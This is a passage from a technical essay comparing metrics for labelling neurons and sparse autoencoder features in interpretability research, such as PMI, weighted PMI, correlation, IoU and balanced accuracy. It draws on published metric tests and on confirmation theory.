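Three years later, Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022) adopted PMI to solve the opposite problem, that descriptions were too generic. Their paper, *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, introduced MILAN, a system that writes a short description of a neuron from the image regions that activate it most. They decided against choosing the description that a person would be most likely to give, because people often gave accurate but generic ones, such as "text" for a neuron that responded specifically to text on screens.

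PMI corrects for this by subtracting the log of how likely people are to use a description regardless of the neuron. In *Demystifying machine-learning systems*, Hernandez told MIT News that "dog" is accurate but not very informative for many neurons in an image classifier. He wanted descriptions as specific as the left side of a German shepherd's ears.

The posterior here is the probability that a person would write a certain description after seeing the neuron's image regions, and the base rate is the probability that they would write it for a randomly chosen neuron. Both depend on how people describe neurons, not on how many inputs fit the description. "Dogs" can therefore have a lower posterior than "beagles", even though every picture of a beagle is a picture of a dog, because someone who writes "beagles" has not written "dogs".

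Full PMI tended to produce ungrammatical descriptions, because it penalised common words such as "the". Hernandez and colleagues therefore used weighted PMI, which in the terms used here is

log P(C|F) − λ log P(C).

This score is the log posterior when λ is 0 and PMI when λ is 1. In between, it equals λ times PMI plus (1 − λ) times the log posterior. For a single feature, it ranks labels in the same order as a weighted geometric mean of the hit rate and the posterior, so at λ = 0.5 the ranking matches that of cosine similarity with on/off values.

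In the example with three labels, with the same counts, the top label is "animal" when λ is below about 0.07, "dog" when it is between 0.07 and 0.86, and "beagle" when it is higher.

| Weighted PMI (bits) | Beagle | Dog | Animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | −2.32 | −0.32 | **−0.07** |
| λ = 0.2 | −0.53 | **1.01** | 0.59 |
| λ = 0.6 | 3.06 | **3.66** | 1.92 |
| λ = 1 | **6.64** | 6.32 | 3.25 |

Any λ below 1 also breaks the tie between "dog" and "dog and bicycle". If bicycles appear in 5% of inputs, as before, adding "and bicycle" lowers the label's score by (1 − λ) × 4.32 bits, which is 3.5 bits when λ is 0.2 and 1.7 bits when λ is 0.6.

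Weighted PMI fails the relevance requirement when λ is below 1. Suppose firing lowers the probability of "outdoors" from 0.95 to 0.90 and raises that of "otter" from 0.01 to 0.30. With λ = 0.2, "outdoors" scores −0.14 bits and "otter" scores −0.41 bits, so "outdoors" ranks first. A researcher who uses weighted PMI should therefore check separately that firing raises the probability of the chosen label.

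Hernandez and colleagues set λ to 0.2, so MILAN is closer to ranking by posterior than to ranking by PMI. MILAN also considers only the 50 descriptions its search finds most probable given the image regions, which excludes extremely rare descriptions that fit poorly. Na and colleagues had no such filter, which may be why PMI worked for Hernandez's group but not for theirs.

Hernandez and colleagues tested the choice by comparing the descriptions with human-written ones, using BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning. They did this for four networks they had left out of MILAN's training data.

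| Network and training images | Posterior only (λ = 0) | Weighted PMI (λ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| AlexNet, Places | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| ResNet, ImageNet | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| ResNet, Places | 0.30 | 0.31 |

Weighted PMI did better each time, but the experiment did not include full PMI. The experiment is also a weak test of whether the descriptions are specific enough, because it treats human descriptions as correct. Many of those human descriptions were too generic, which is why Hernandez and colleagues turned to PMI.

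### Comparing scores on neurons with known labels

A classifier's final layer has one neuron for each class, so the correct label for each neuron is known. Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, used these known labels to compare four scores on a ResNet-50 network trained to recognise the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Their method compares a neuron's activations with the CLIP model's estimates of how well each candidate label fits each image, so nobody has to label the images.

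The four scores were:

- Cosine similarity between the neuron's activations and CLIP's estimates.
- Rank reorder, which is highest when the neuron and CLIP put the images in the same order.
- Weighted PMI with λ = 0.6, using the 28 images that activate the neuron most.
- SoftWPMI, a version with λ = 1 that uses the top 100 images and gives slightly less weight to those further down the list.

The table shows how often each score chose the correct class. The last column averages the results for four sets of images.

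| Score | ImageNet images | CIFAR-100 images | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 15.9% | 8.5% | 10.4% |
| Rank reorder | 89.8% | 36.3% | 68.4% |
| Weighted PMI | 87.0% | 23.8% | 61.2% |
| SoftWPMI | 95.0% | 46.2% | 76.8% |

SoftWPMI came first on all four sets of images. When the candidates were 20,000 common English words instead, its lead almost disappeared. The average similarity between the chosen word and the correct class name was 0.453 for SoftWPMI and 0.448 for weighted PMI, and weighted PMI scored slightly higher on ImageNet images.

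Cosine similarity did badly here, although it chose "dog" in the example with on/off activations. Oikarinen and Weng suggest that it gave too much weight to images that hardly activated the neuron. An activation threshold sets those weak activations to zero, so a score can behave very differently with and without a threshold.

These results do not show that λ should be 1. SoftWPMI also differs from weighted PMI in the number of images, their weights and a setting that controls how sharply CLIP separates the labels. Oikarinen and Weng chose the weighted PMI settings that worked best on the final layer of ResNet-50, the same layer as in the table. The 1,000 classes are also alternatives to one another, so the test never required a choice between "beagle", "dog" and "animal".

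The way CLIP-Dissect calculates base rates also suits this test. For each neuron in the layer, it estimates the probability that all of the neuron's top images show a concept, then averages these probabilities rather than counting the images that show the concept. With λ = 1, a label scores highly if it fits this neuron much better than it fits the average neuron. In a final layer, where each class has its own neuron, the correct label should therefore score highly. In an earlier layer with 50 neurons for dogs, the same score would penalise "dog" for all 50.

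Because CLIP gives every label some probability for every image, the method can choose a label that none of the images show. Using images from CIFAR-100, which has no pictures of dogs, the method correctly labelled 46 of the 118 final-layer neurons for dog breeds. Counting could not do this, because a breed with no pictures has a base rate of zero and no hit rate.

### Sparse autoencoders and recent methods

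Much of the later work labels sparse autoencoder features instead of single neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a large set of directions, using only a few for each input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used one to extract features from a small language model.

According to Oikarinen and colleagues, that work evaluated labels by rank correlation. A language model predicts a feature's activations from its label, and the score is the correlation between the rank orders of the predicted and real activations. Features fire rarely, so to save effort the sample combined highly activating inputs with random ones.

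This sampling can change which label scores highest, because it makes firing far more common than it is in the full dataset. In the example with three labels, suppose half the sample comes from the feature's 100 firings and half is drawn at random from all 10,000 inputs. The expected correlation is then about 0.33 for "beagle", 0.81 for "dog" and 0.86 for "animal". In the full dataset, it was 0.80 for "dog" and only 0.28 for "animal". Most of the animals that don't make the feature fire are missing from the sample, so they barely lower the correlation for "animal".

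Newer methods still differ in which probability they use. A 2025 method by Srinivas and colleagues, covered in the survey by Oikarinen and colleagues, generates inputs that show the concept and measures how often the neuron is active on them, which is the hit rate. Bai and colleagues, also in 2025, asked people whether a description fitted the most activating inputs, which is close to measuring the posterior. For the feature in the example, the first measure would favour "beagle" and the second "animal".

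Knauer and Rodner (2026), in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, start from average mutual information instead. For each concept, they rank all the neurons by their mutual information with it. A neuron's "surprisal" for the concept is −log of the share of neurons that rank at least as high, so it is highest for the top-ranked neuron. Its "selectivity" for the concept is that surprisal divided by the sum of its surprisals for all the concepts.

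For a single neuron, this sum is the same for every concept, so both scores put the concepts in the same order. Because the label depends on the other neurons, a neuron that ranks second in the network for "beagle" and tenth for "dog" gets the label "beagle", even if it has more mutual information with "dog".

Knauer and Rodner applied the scores to TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, using hospital records and diagnostic codes. In two of four prediction tasks, they found a neuron with a statistically significant link to a concept. The strongest link was between a neuron in the last layer and congenital conditions, with a selectivity of 0.73 out of a possible 1. The neuron's surprisal of 6.13 means it ranked about fifth of 2,304 neurons for that concept.

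The diagnostic codes form a hierarchy, which complicates the selectivity score. A neuron that responds to dogs will usually also rank highly for "beagle" and "animal", so adding those concepts to the list lowers its selectivity for "dog" even though the neuron has not changed. Knauer and Rodner acknowledge that shorter concept lists tend to give higher selectivity and that their significance tests do not account for hierarchies.

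Other researchers compare whole distributions of activations instead of setting a threshold. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues score how well a feature separates concepts with a measure based on Jensen–Shannon divergence. When two concepts are weighted equally, this divergence is the mutual information between the feature's activation and which concept an input shows. It can show that a feature separates dogs from cats, but like any mutual information, it does not determine which of them the feature should be named after.

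### Finding a direction for a concept

Researchers also start with a concept and look for the direction in activation space that represents it. The choice of directions strongly affects how many concepts they match. Bau and colleagues replaced the neurons' own axes in a 256-neuron layer with a random set of perpendicular directions. The new axes preserved all the information in the layer but matched 80% fewer distinct concepts.

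One way to find a direction for "dog" is to maximise the mean activation difference. Let **x** be the list of a layer's activations on an input, and let **w** be a direction of length 1. The activation along **w** is the projection **w**·**x**. Let **δ** be the average of **x** over dog inputs minus its average over all other inputs. The mean activation difference along **w** is **w**·**δ**, which is largest when **w** points the same way as **δ**. This is called the difference-of-means direction.

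Another way is to maximise the correlation between the activation and the presence of a dog. This also takes into account how much the activation varies. Let **Σ** be the layer's covariance matrix, which lists the variance of each neuron on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair elsewhere. The variance of the activation along **w** is **w**ᵀ**Σw**, so the correlation is proportional to

**w**·**δ** / √(**w**ᵀ**Σw**).

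This is largest when **w** points the same way as **Σ**⁻¹**δ**, the difference of means multiplied by the inverse of the covariance matrix. The inverse gives less weight to neurons that vary a lot.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, each on average 1 unit more active on dogs than on other inputs, so **δ** = (1, 1). Their activations are uncorrelated, with variances 1 and 4. Maximising the mean difference gives the direction (1, 1), which weights the neurons equally. Maximising the correlation gives (1/1, 1/4) = (1, 0.25), which gives the first neuron four times the weight of the second. The cosine between the two directions is 1.25/(√2 × √1.0625) ≈ 0.857, so they are about 31 degrees apart.

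To compare the two directions as signals, we assume that activations are normally distributed with these same variances both among dogs and among other inputs. (Using the covariance within each group instead of the overall covariance does not change the direction that maximises the correlation.) The average for dogs is then 0.89 standard deviations above the average for other inputs along the difference-of-means direction, and 1.12 along the direction that maximises the correlation. If we set each threshold to give a false-alarm rate of 5%, the hit rates are about 0.23 and 0.30. With a base rate of 0.10, the posterior probabilities that the input is a dog are about 0.33 and 0.40.

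At these thresholds, d, r and l are all higher for the direction with the higher correlation, because it gives the higher posterior. Mean activation difference is higher for the other direction, because this measure ignores the variation within each group. The first neuron alone is a better signal than the difference-of-means direction, since its averages in the two groups are one standard deviation apart.

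The difference-of-means direction also depends on the scale of each neuron. If we halve the second neuron's activations and double its outgoing weights, the network's outputs stay the same, but **δ** becomes (1, 0.5). The difference-of-means direction now gives the signal that maximises correlation. The correlation method gives that signal on either scale.

That is a good reason to prefer correlation for detecting a concept, but researchers also use directions as steering vectors, which they add to a network's activations to change its behaviour. Adding **δ** to the activations for every input without a dog moves their average exactly to the dog average. Adding a multiple of **Σ**⁻¹**δ** generally does not, because it changes the second neuron too little compared with the first.

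The method used to find a direction can also affect its label. Suppose the second neuron varies so much because it responds strongly to grass as well as to dogs. The difference-of-means direction gives that neuron as much weight as the first, so many of the direction's highest activations may come from grass without dogs. If a researcher looked for a "dog" direction this way and then labelled it by the posterior among its top inputs, they might call it "grass".

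## What happens when labelling metrics are tested

Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 labelling metrics in two ways. They checked whether each metric's score falls when a correct label is made too narrow or too broad, and how well each metric identifies the correct labels of neurons with a known function.

### The "pet" neuron

Oikarinen and colleagues' opening example is an imaginary neuron that fires only on pets. The dataset has six pictures (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo), and the neuron fires on the dogs and the cat. They give the values in the top three rows of the table, and the other rows follow from the same counts.

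| | Dog | Cat | Pet | Animal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior (their "recall") | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1 | 1 |
| Hit rate (their "precision") | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| IoU | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.50 |
| d | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0 |
| r, or PMI (bits) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Likelihood ratio | 4 | 2.5 | infinite | undefined |

The posterior is the same for "pet" and "animal", while the hit rate and r are each tied across "pet", "dog" and "cat". IoU and d are highest for "pet" alone, as is the likelihood ratio among the labels for which it has a value. However, this example is an easy test for d because half the pictures show pets. A label that is too broad lowers d much less when the correct concept is rare.

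### Halving and doubling the labels

The general tests start from a neuron and its correct concept. In the missing labels test, each input that shows the concept has a 50% chance of losing its label. In the extra labels test, randomly chosen other inputs gain the label until about twice as many inputs have it. Oikarinen and colleagues rescale every metric to run from 0 to 1 and record the share of neurons for which the altered labels score more than 0.001 below the correct ones. A metric passes if that share is above 90% in both tests, for real neurons and for simulated neurons that match a concept perfectly.

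These are confirmation theory's two problems about irrelevant additions. Dropping labels at random has the same effect as adding an irrelevant condition to the concept, such as "and a coin landed heads", and spreading labels over random inputs is equivalent to adding an irrelevant alternative. We should therefore expect any metric that ranks labels by hit rate alone to fail the missing labels test.

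The real neurons came from eight settings. Four used final-layer or hidden neurons in networks trained on ImageNet or on Places365, a dataset of scenes. Two used detectors for 112 features of birds, such as wing colour, and two used the final-layer neurons that predict the 500 most common tokens in a small and a large version of the language model GPT-2. Nobody knows the correct labels for the 2,560 hidden neurons, so Oikarinen and colleagues treated the concept with the highest IoU as each neuron's correct label.

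The table gives the average share of real neurons for which the altered label scored lower.

| Metric | Missing labels | Extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior ("recall") | 98.66% | 0.00% |
| Hit rate ("precision") | 45.73% | 99.81% |
| Accuracy | 23.79% | 70.37% |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.65% | 53.67% |
| Inverse balanced accuracy | 64.18% | 99.50% |
| Mean activation difference | 59.81% | 99.34% |
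| Weighted PMI | 95.89% | 58.84% |
| F1-score | 93.68% | 99.82% |
| IoU | 93.62% | 99.81% |
| Cosine similarity | 99.45% | 99.26% |
| Correlation | 99.41% | 99.92% |
| Correlation, top-and-random sample | 87.83% | 60.26% |

The posterior scores 0% on the extra-labels test because adding labels can only raise its value. The hit rate scores 45.73% on the missing-labels test, close to the 50% expected by chance, because its value rises or falls at random when labels are removed.

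The five metrics that pass are correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU and the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC). AUPRC summarises the trade-off between hit rate and posterior as a threshold varies. But correlation fails if researchers calculate it on a sample that mixes the strongest activations with random inputs, because such samples favour broad labels.

The pass rule uses averages, which hide some failures. On the final layer of the Places365 network, F1 and IoU fell for only 57% of neurons when labels were missing. The threshold may be the cause. If a neuron fires on far fewer inputs than the number that show the concept, IoU nearly equals the hit rate and has the same weakness.

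Passing these tests is also only weak evidence that a metric is reliable. Oikarinen and colleagues show that randomly removing labels lowers the expected IoU whenever the label overlaps with the firings at all, so IoU would do equally well if the starting label were wrong. They describe their tests as necessary but not sufficient conditions for a reliable metric.

### Why rare concepts cause most failures

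Accuracy is the share of inputs on which the label and the neuron agree. For a simulated neuron that matches its concept perfectly, each extra label creates one disagreement, so doubling the labels lowers accuracy by the concept's base rate. That is a drop of 0.1 for a concept present in 10% of inputs, but only 0.0001 for one present in 0.01%, which is too small to count.

Most of the failing metrics change too little when extra labels are added to a rare concept. Doubling the labels lowers balanced accuracy by P(C)/[2P(¬C)], which is 0.056 at a base rate of 0.1 but only 0.0005 at a base rate of 0.001. In the bird datasets, where every concept appears on at least 5% of inputs, balanced accuracy passed both tests for every neuron. With GPT-2, it fell for fewer than 10% of neurons when labels were added.

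Unlike the posterior's failure, these failures depend on the cut-off of 0.001. On one ImageNet network, balanced accuracy fell by more than 0.0001 for 99.8% of neurons in the extra labels test, but by more than 0.01 for only 3.8%. The correct label almost always scored higher, but by a tiny margin. The posterior scored 0% at every cut-off. Oikarinen and colleagues reply that balanced accuracy will fail at any cut-off if the concept is rare enough.

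A tiny margin is enough if the feature matches its concept exactly, but real features rarely do. The feature that fires on 80 of 100 dogs also fires on 15 of 900 other animals, which is enough to make d higher for "animal" than for "dog".

Oikarinen and colleagues also replaced the random changes with real broader and narrower classes from WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a hierarchy. They call the results essentially identical, and the same five metrics passed, but balanced accuracy penalised the broader class for 65% of neurons, compared with 0% when the extra labels were random. A real broader class can be many times larger than the class it contains, which would explain the bigger penalty. The random test therefore somewhat exaggerates how often balanced accuracy fails to penalise labels that are too broad.

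### The metrics as confirmation measures

The appendix to the study defines balanced accuracy as the average of P(C|F) and P(¬C|¬F). Since P(¬C|¬F) = 1 − P(C|¬F), this equals

[1 + P(C|F) − P(C|¬F)]/2.

Balanced accuracy increases with the difference between the concept's probability when the feature fires and its probability when the feature does not fire. Multiplying that difference by P(¬F) gives d. For a single feature, P(¬F) is the same for every label, so balanced accuracy ranks labels exactly as d does. Its scores of 98.65% and 53.67% are therefore evidence about d, which reliably penalises labels that are too narrow but often barely penalises labels that are too broad.

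Inverse balanced accuracy is the average of P(F|C) and P(¬F|¬C), or

[1 + P(F|C) − P(F|¬C)]/2.

This is a rescaling of Nozick's measure of evidence, the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. It errs in the opposite direction, with 64.18% on missing labels and 99.50% on extra ones. If a label covers only half the dogs, the other half count as false alarms, but when dogs are rare these hardly raise the false-alarm rate.

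Neither l nor unweighted PMI is among the 18 metrics. PMI's result can be inferred from the hit rate row in the table, because PMI ranks a feature's labels by hit rate, but no row gives the result for l. For the feature that fires on 80 of 100 dogs and 20 other inputs, halving the labels would lower the likelihood ratio from 396 to about 133, and doubling them would lower it to about 199, so l should favour the correct label in both tests. It would still fail on the simulated neurons, which have no false alarms, because the ratio would be infinite for both the correct label and the doubled one.

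The test includes weighted PMI, but its score is weak evidence about ordinary PMI. On extra labels, weighted PMI scored 0% in three of the eight settings and between 79% and 100% in the others. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute such differences to parameter choices, especially a small λ, which barely penalises common labels. Their formula also adds up the log of the concept's score on each firing input, whereas ordinary PMI takes the log of the share of firings that show the concept. Removing the label from a firing input can therefore lower the total sharply, even with λ at 1, where ordinary PMI would not change.

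Insensitivity to missing labels can be useful. Some researchers generate pictures of a concept and compare the neuron's response to them with its response to an ordinary dataset, treating every picture in the dataset as a negative example. Some of those pictures will show the concept, so the labels are incomplete. The gaps hardly affect the hit rate and related metrics, but they would lower a correct label's score on IoU or correlation. Oikarinen and colleagues accept this use but advise against relying on such metrics alone. They suggest measuring the hit rate on generated inputs, estimating the posterior by asking people to judge the top activations, and combining the two into an F1-score.

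*A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) still used hit rate to confirm labels. It examined 64 neurons and confirmed labels for the 32 with target activation of at least 80%. One of them, labelled "snowy mountain", had target activation of 95% and non-target activation of about 53%. If we read these as a hit rate and a false-alarm rate, the likelihood ratio is only 1.8. In a dataset where 1% of images showed snowy mountains, the neuron's firing would raise the probability that an image showed one from 1% to 1.8%. The study also ran a significance test, which 29 of the 32 neurons passed, but a significant difference between target and non-target responses can still be small.

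*Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) reports three scores for each label. One is the neuron's average activation on images generated from the label. The paper says this does not assess specificity, since a neuron may respond strongly to many prompts. Another measures how well activation separates those images from random ones. It resembles the metric that Oikarinen and colleagues call inverse AUC, which favours labels that are too narrow (52.81% on missing labels and 99.99% on extra ones). The third is the correlation between activations and a model's estimates of how strongly real images show the concept, so it is the most likely of the three to detect a label that is too narrow.

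### Correlation as a compromise

With on/off activations, correlation combines the two differences inside balanced accuracy and inverse balanced accuracy. When firing and the concept are positively related,

correlation = √{[P(C|F) − P(C|¬F)] × [P(F|C) − P(F|¬C)]}.

Correlation is the geometric mean of the two differences. In the example with three labels, the difference in the concept's probability is 0.20 for "beagle", 0.80 for "dog" and 0.86 for "animal", and the difference in the feature's firing rate is 0.99, 0.80 and 0.09 respectively. "Dog" has the highest correlation because the product of its two differences is the largest, although it ranks second on each difference alone.

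The formula also explains why correlation passes both tests. If a feature matches a rare concept perfectly, halving the labels halves the difference in the concept's probability and hardly changes the difference in firing rate. Doubling the labels instead halves the difference in firing rate and hardly changes the difference in the concept's probability. In both cases, correlation falls from 1 to about 0.7, however rare the concept is.

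Correlation is also the geometric mean of two values of Z, one for the concept given firing and one for firing given the concept. For a single feature, the first depends only on the false-alarm rate and the second only on the hit rate. Correlation therefore rises if the hit rate rises or the false-alarm rate falls while the other stays the same, as the strengthened law of likelihood requires.

As a measure of evidence, however, correlation has symmetries that Eells and Fitelson reject. In their card example, "seven of spades" proves that the card is black, while "not the seven of spades" hardly bears on whether it is, yet their correlations with "black" are 0.14 and −0.14. The low score for "seven of spades" is reasonable for labelling. If a device lit up only for the seven of spades, "black" would be a poor description of what it signals, because it would not light up for the other 25 black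 cards.

Using correlation to score labels means choosing to penalize a label that is too narrow about as much as one that is too broad. Suppose a dataset contains 100 dogs, a feature fires on exactly those inputs, and someone uses a label to predict when it fires. A label that covers only half the dogs gives 50 wrong predictions, and one that covers all the dogs and 100 other inputs gives 100. Anyone who wants the fewest errors should prefer the narrow label, although the two labels have almost the same correlation with the feature and exactly the same F1-score.

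### Neurons with known functions

In the other experiment, Oikarinen and colleagues scored every neuron in a set against every concept on a list and checked whether the correct pairs scored higher than the incorrect ones. They measured this with the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is 1 if every correct pair scores higher than every incorrect pair and close to 0 for random guessing. They ran the experiment in ten settings, choosing thresholds on 5% of the neurons and testing on the rest.

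Correlation had the highest average, 0.8765, ahead of cosine similarity at 0.8666. The posterior averaged 0.6722. But cosine similarity has a serious flaw. Adding 1 to every activation of the neurons in a bird network cut its score from 0.90 to 0.04 and left the other metrics unchanged. The next layer could cancel such a shift, so it is irrelevant to what a neuron does.

Two of the ten settings show the effect of nested concepts. Both use the same ImageNet network and the dataset's own labels, but one adds 400 broader classes to the original 1,000, with a neuron for each new class.

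| Metric | Average of ten settings | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | ImageNet with broader classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior ("recall") | 0.6722 | 0.9989 | 0.0832 |
| Hit rate ("precision") | 0.8039 | 0.9989 | 0.8592 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.7979 | 0.9989 | 0.7463 |
| Inverse balanced accuracy | 0.8087 | 0.9989 | 0.8610 |
| F1-score and IoU | 0.8140 | 0.9989 | 0.8759 |
| Mean activation difference | 0.6952 | 0.9994 | 0.1866 |
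| Correlation | 0.8765 | 0.9998 | 0.9399 |

With the 1,000 original classes, the first five rows are identical. The classes are equally common and the neurons all fire on the same share of inputs, so each of these scores depends only on how many of a neuron's firings are on inputs from the class. Tests of this kind therefore can't distinguish the measures. When broader classes are added, the results differ, and the posterior performs very badly because a broader class always has at least as high a posterior as the correct one.

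Within each setting, the researchers count the same top fraction of every neuron's activations as firing. This keeps the firing rate constant, so d would rank pairs in the same order as balanced accuracy, and PMI would rank them in the same order as the hit rate. The averages would therefore be about 0.798 for d and 0.804 for PMI, a difference too small to show that either measure is better.

Even the nested setting favours PMI over d. Of the 1,400 neurons, 1,000 stand for the narrowest classes on the list, so a measure biased towards narrow labels cannot give them labels that are too narrow. A fairer test would include more neurons for broad concepts, with many narrower concepts among the candidate labels for each.

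Correlation's lead over F1 and IoU is also hard to interpret, because correlation was computed from the full range of activations, while F1 and IoU were computed after applying a threshold, which Oikarinen and colleagues suggest loses information. They also warn that final-layer neurons may differ systematically from hidden ones.

### Whether the right label must match the firings

Both tests assume that the right label applies to exactly the inputs on which the feature fires. Oikarinen and colleagues say the aim is to give people an understandable approximation of the function from inputs to activation. They count "dog" as too general a label for a neuron that responds to dogs only outdoors, and too specific for one that responds to both dogs and buses.

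For prediction, a label should apply to exactly the inputs on which the feature fires, because such a label predicts every firing and makes no false predictions. A metric that scores any other label equally well is unsuitable for this purpose, which rules out using the posterior or the hit rate alone. But when no candidate label matches the firings exactly, this standard does not determine how to weigh missed firings against false predictions.

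A theorist who ties content to use can reject the matching standard altogether. Suppose that, over 10,000 occasions, a monkey calls on all 10 when a snake is present, all 90 when a snake-shaped stick is present, and no others. The label "snake or snake-shaped stick" has a correlation of 1 with the call, while "snake" has a correlation of only 0.31, and all five passing metrics would rank the longer label higher. If the call persists because it saves monkeys from snakes, the theorist will say that it means "snake" and that 90 of the calls are mistakes. Under the matching standard, none of the calls is a mistake, because whatever reliably sets off the call becomes part of its meaning.

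This is Fodor's disjunction problem again, and a better metric cannot settle it, because the tests reward a metric for noticing improvements in fit.

Oikarinen and colleagues distinguish explanations of what activates a neuron from explanations of how its activation changes the network's output. They consider the two equally important and say an ideal account of a neuron would cover both, possibly with different explanations. Their tests cover only what activates the neuron. A researcher who defines a feature's content by its causal role needs to change the feature's activation and observe the output, because two features that activate identically can have different effects on later layers.

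### Features that match no concept on the list

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) make the matching assumption explicit in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*. They identify a concept with its extension, the set of things it applies to, and contrast this with the Platonic view that a concept exists independently of its instances. A neuron also defines a set, the inputs that activate it, so labelling a neuron means finding a human concept whose set matches the neuron's.

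Zhang and colleagues show that searching from concept to neuron and from neuron to concept can give different answers. In one experiment, they trained sparse autoencoders on points in a plane that formed 12 partly overlapping clusters, and treated each cluster as a concept. For each concept, they found the neurons active on all of its training examples and the region where those neurons are all active. They called a concept a "parent" if its region contained all of another concept, and a "child" if it lay inside another concept's region and its own region contained no other concept.

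They then took the neuron or combination of neurons selected for each concept and used F1 to find the concept that matched it best. For parent concepts, the best match was a different concept in 83% of cases with one type of autoencoder and 80% with another. For child concepts, the figures were 2.5% and 4.8%. F1 passes both label tests, so these errors do not come from the bias that the tests detect. The best available detector of a concept can fit another concept better. For example, the feature that best indicates dogs may have "beagle" as its best label.

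None of the 12 labels included another, so the hierarchy in this experiment came from the shape of the data. Zhang and colleagues call the resulting structure a concept lattice, which orders activation regions by which ones contain others. They warn that families of features may reflect the autoencoder's geometry rather than relations of meaning.

They also examined 36 sparse autoencoders for the language model Gemma-2-2B, using concepts such as "starts with s" and "starts with st", which are exactly nested. For each letter, they took the neurons that fired on at least 70% of the tokens starting with it and chose the one that fired on the fewest tokens overall. That neuron approximately matched the letter in only 5% of cases. The neuron for "b" also fired on "getBean" and "listBox". A rule for "b" scored 0.93 on held-out tokens but had an F1-score of only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary, so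 a restricted test set can hide a mismatch.

The neurons seldom had the same nesting as their labels. Among 58,104 pairs of nested concepts, the inputs that activated the narrower concept's neuron were a strict subset of those that activated the broader concept's neuron in only 0.8% of cases. In 39%, the two concepts shared a neuron. A list containing "beagle", "dog" and "animal" may therefore not include the category that a feature follows, and in that case choosing a better measure will only yield the closest of the wrong labels.

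A feature's misses raise the same question as its false alarms. In one autoencoder, the neuron for "s" missed 682 tokens that start with "s", and 306 of them activated a neuron for the fragment "st" instead. On the matching standard, "starts with s" is too broad a label for this neuron. A theorist who looks at use could say either that the neuron represents an initial "s" and sometimes misses it, or that it shares that role with the "st" neuron, since the counts fit both descriptions.

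### Separate scores for strength and exclusivity

A single combined score cannot show whether a neuron responds to one concept or several. Knauer and Rodner's separate scores for saliency and selectivity address this, but their original saliency score ranked each neuron against the others. *ConceptTracer* (Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner, 2026) removes that dependence by defining saliency as the mutual information between a neuron's activation and a concept, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. It defines selectivity as the concept's share of the neuron's total saliency over all the listed concepts.

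As with the original scores, saliency and selectivity rank a single neuron's labels in the same order, so selectivity adds information only when neurons are compared with each other. For example, two neurons may be equally informative about heart failure, while one of them is also informative about a dozen other conditions.

The new study applied these scores to a later version of TabPFN, the model for tables of data, again using hospital records and diagnostic codes. To test for chance associations, Knauer and colleagues shuffled whole sets of codes among patients, which preserves the hierarchy among the codes. Fewer than 1% of neurons were significantly salient and selective for a concept. One neuron in the earliest layer responded to a group of fluid and electrolyte disorders. Its saliency for that group was 0.12 higher than for the neighbouring code, volume depletion.

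Selectivity does not help to choose between broad and narrow labels. The study used 24 high-level codes, 282 mid-level codes and 354 low-level codes. The significant pairs formed two clusters, and selectivity was higher for the high-level codes than for the rest. Knauer and colleagues attribute the gap to how they calculate the shares, which gives higher selectivity when the list of codes is shorter. A higher selectivity for "diseases of the circulatory system" than for "heart failure" may therefore reflect the number of codes at each level rather than what the neuron responds to.
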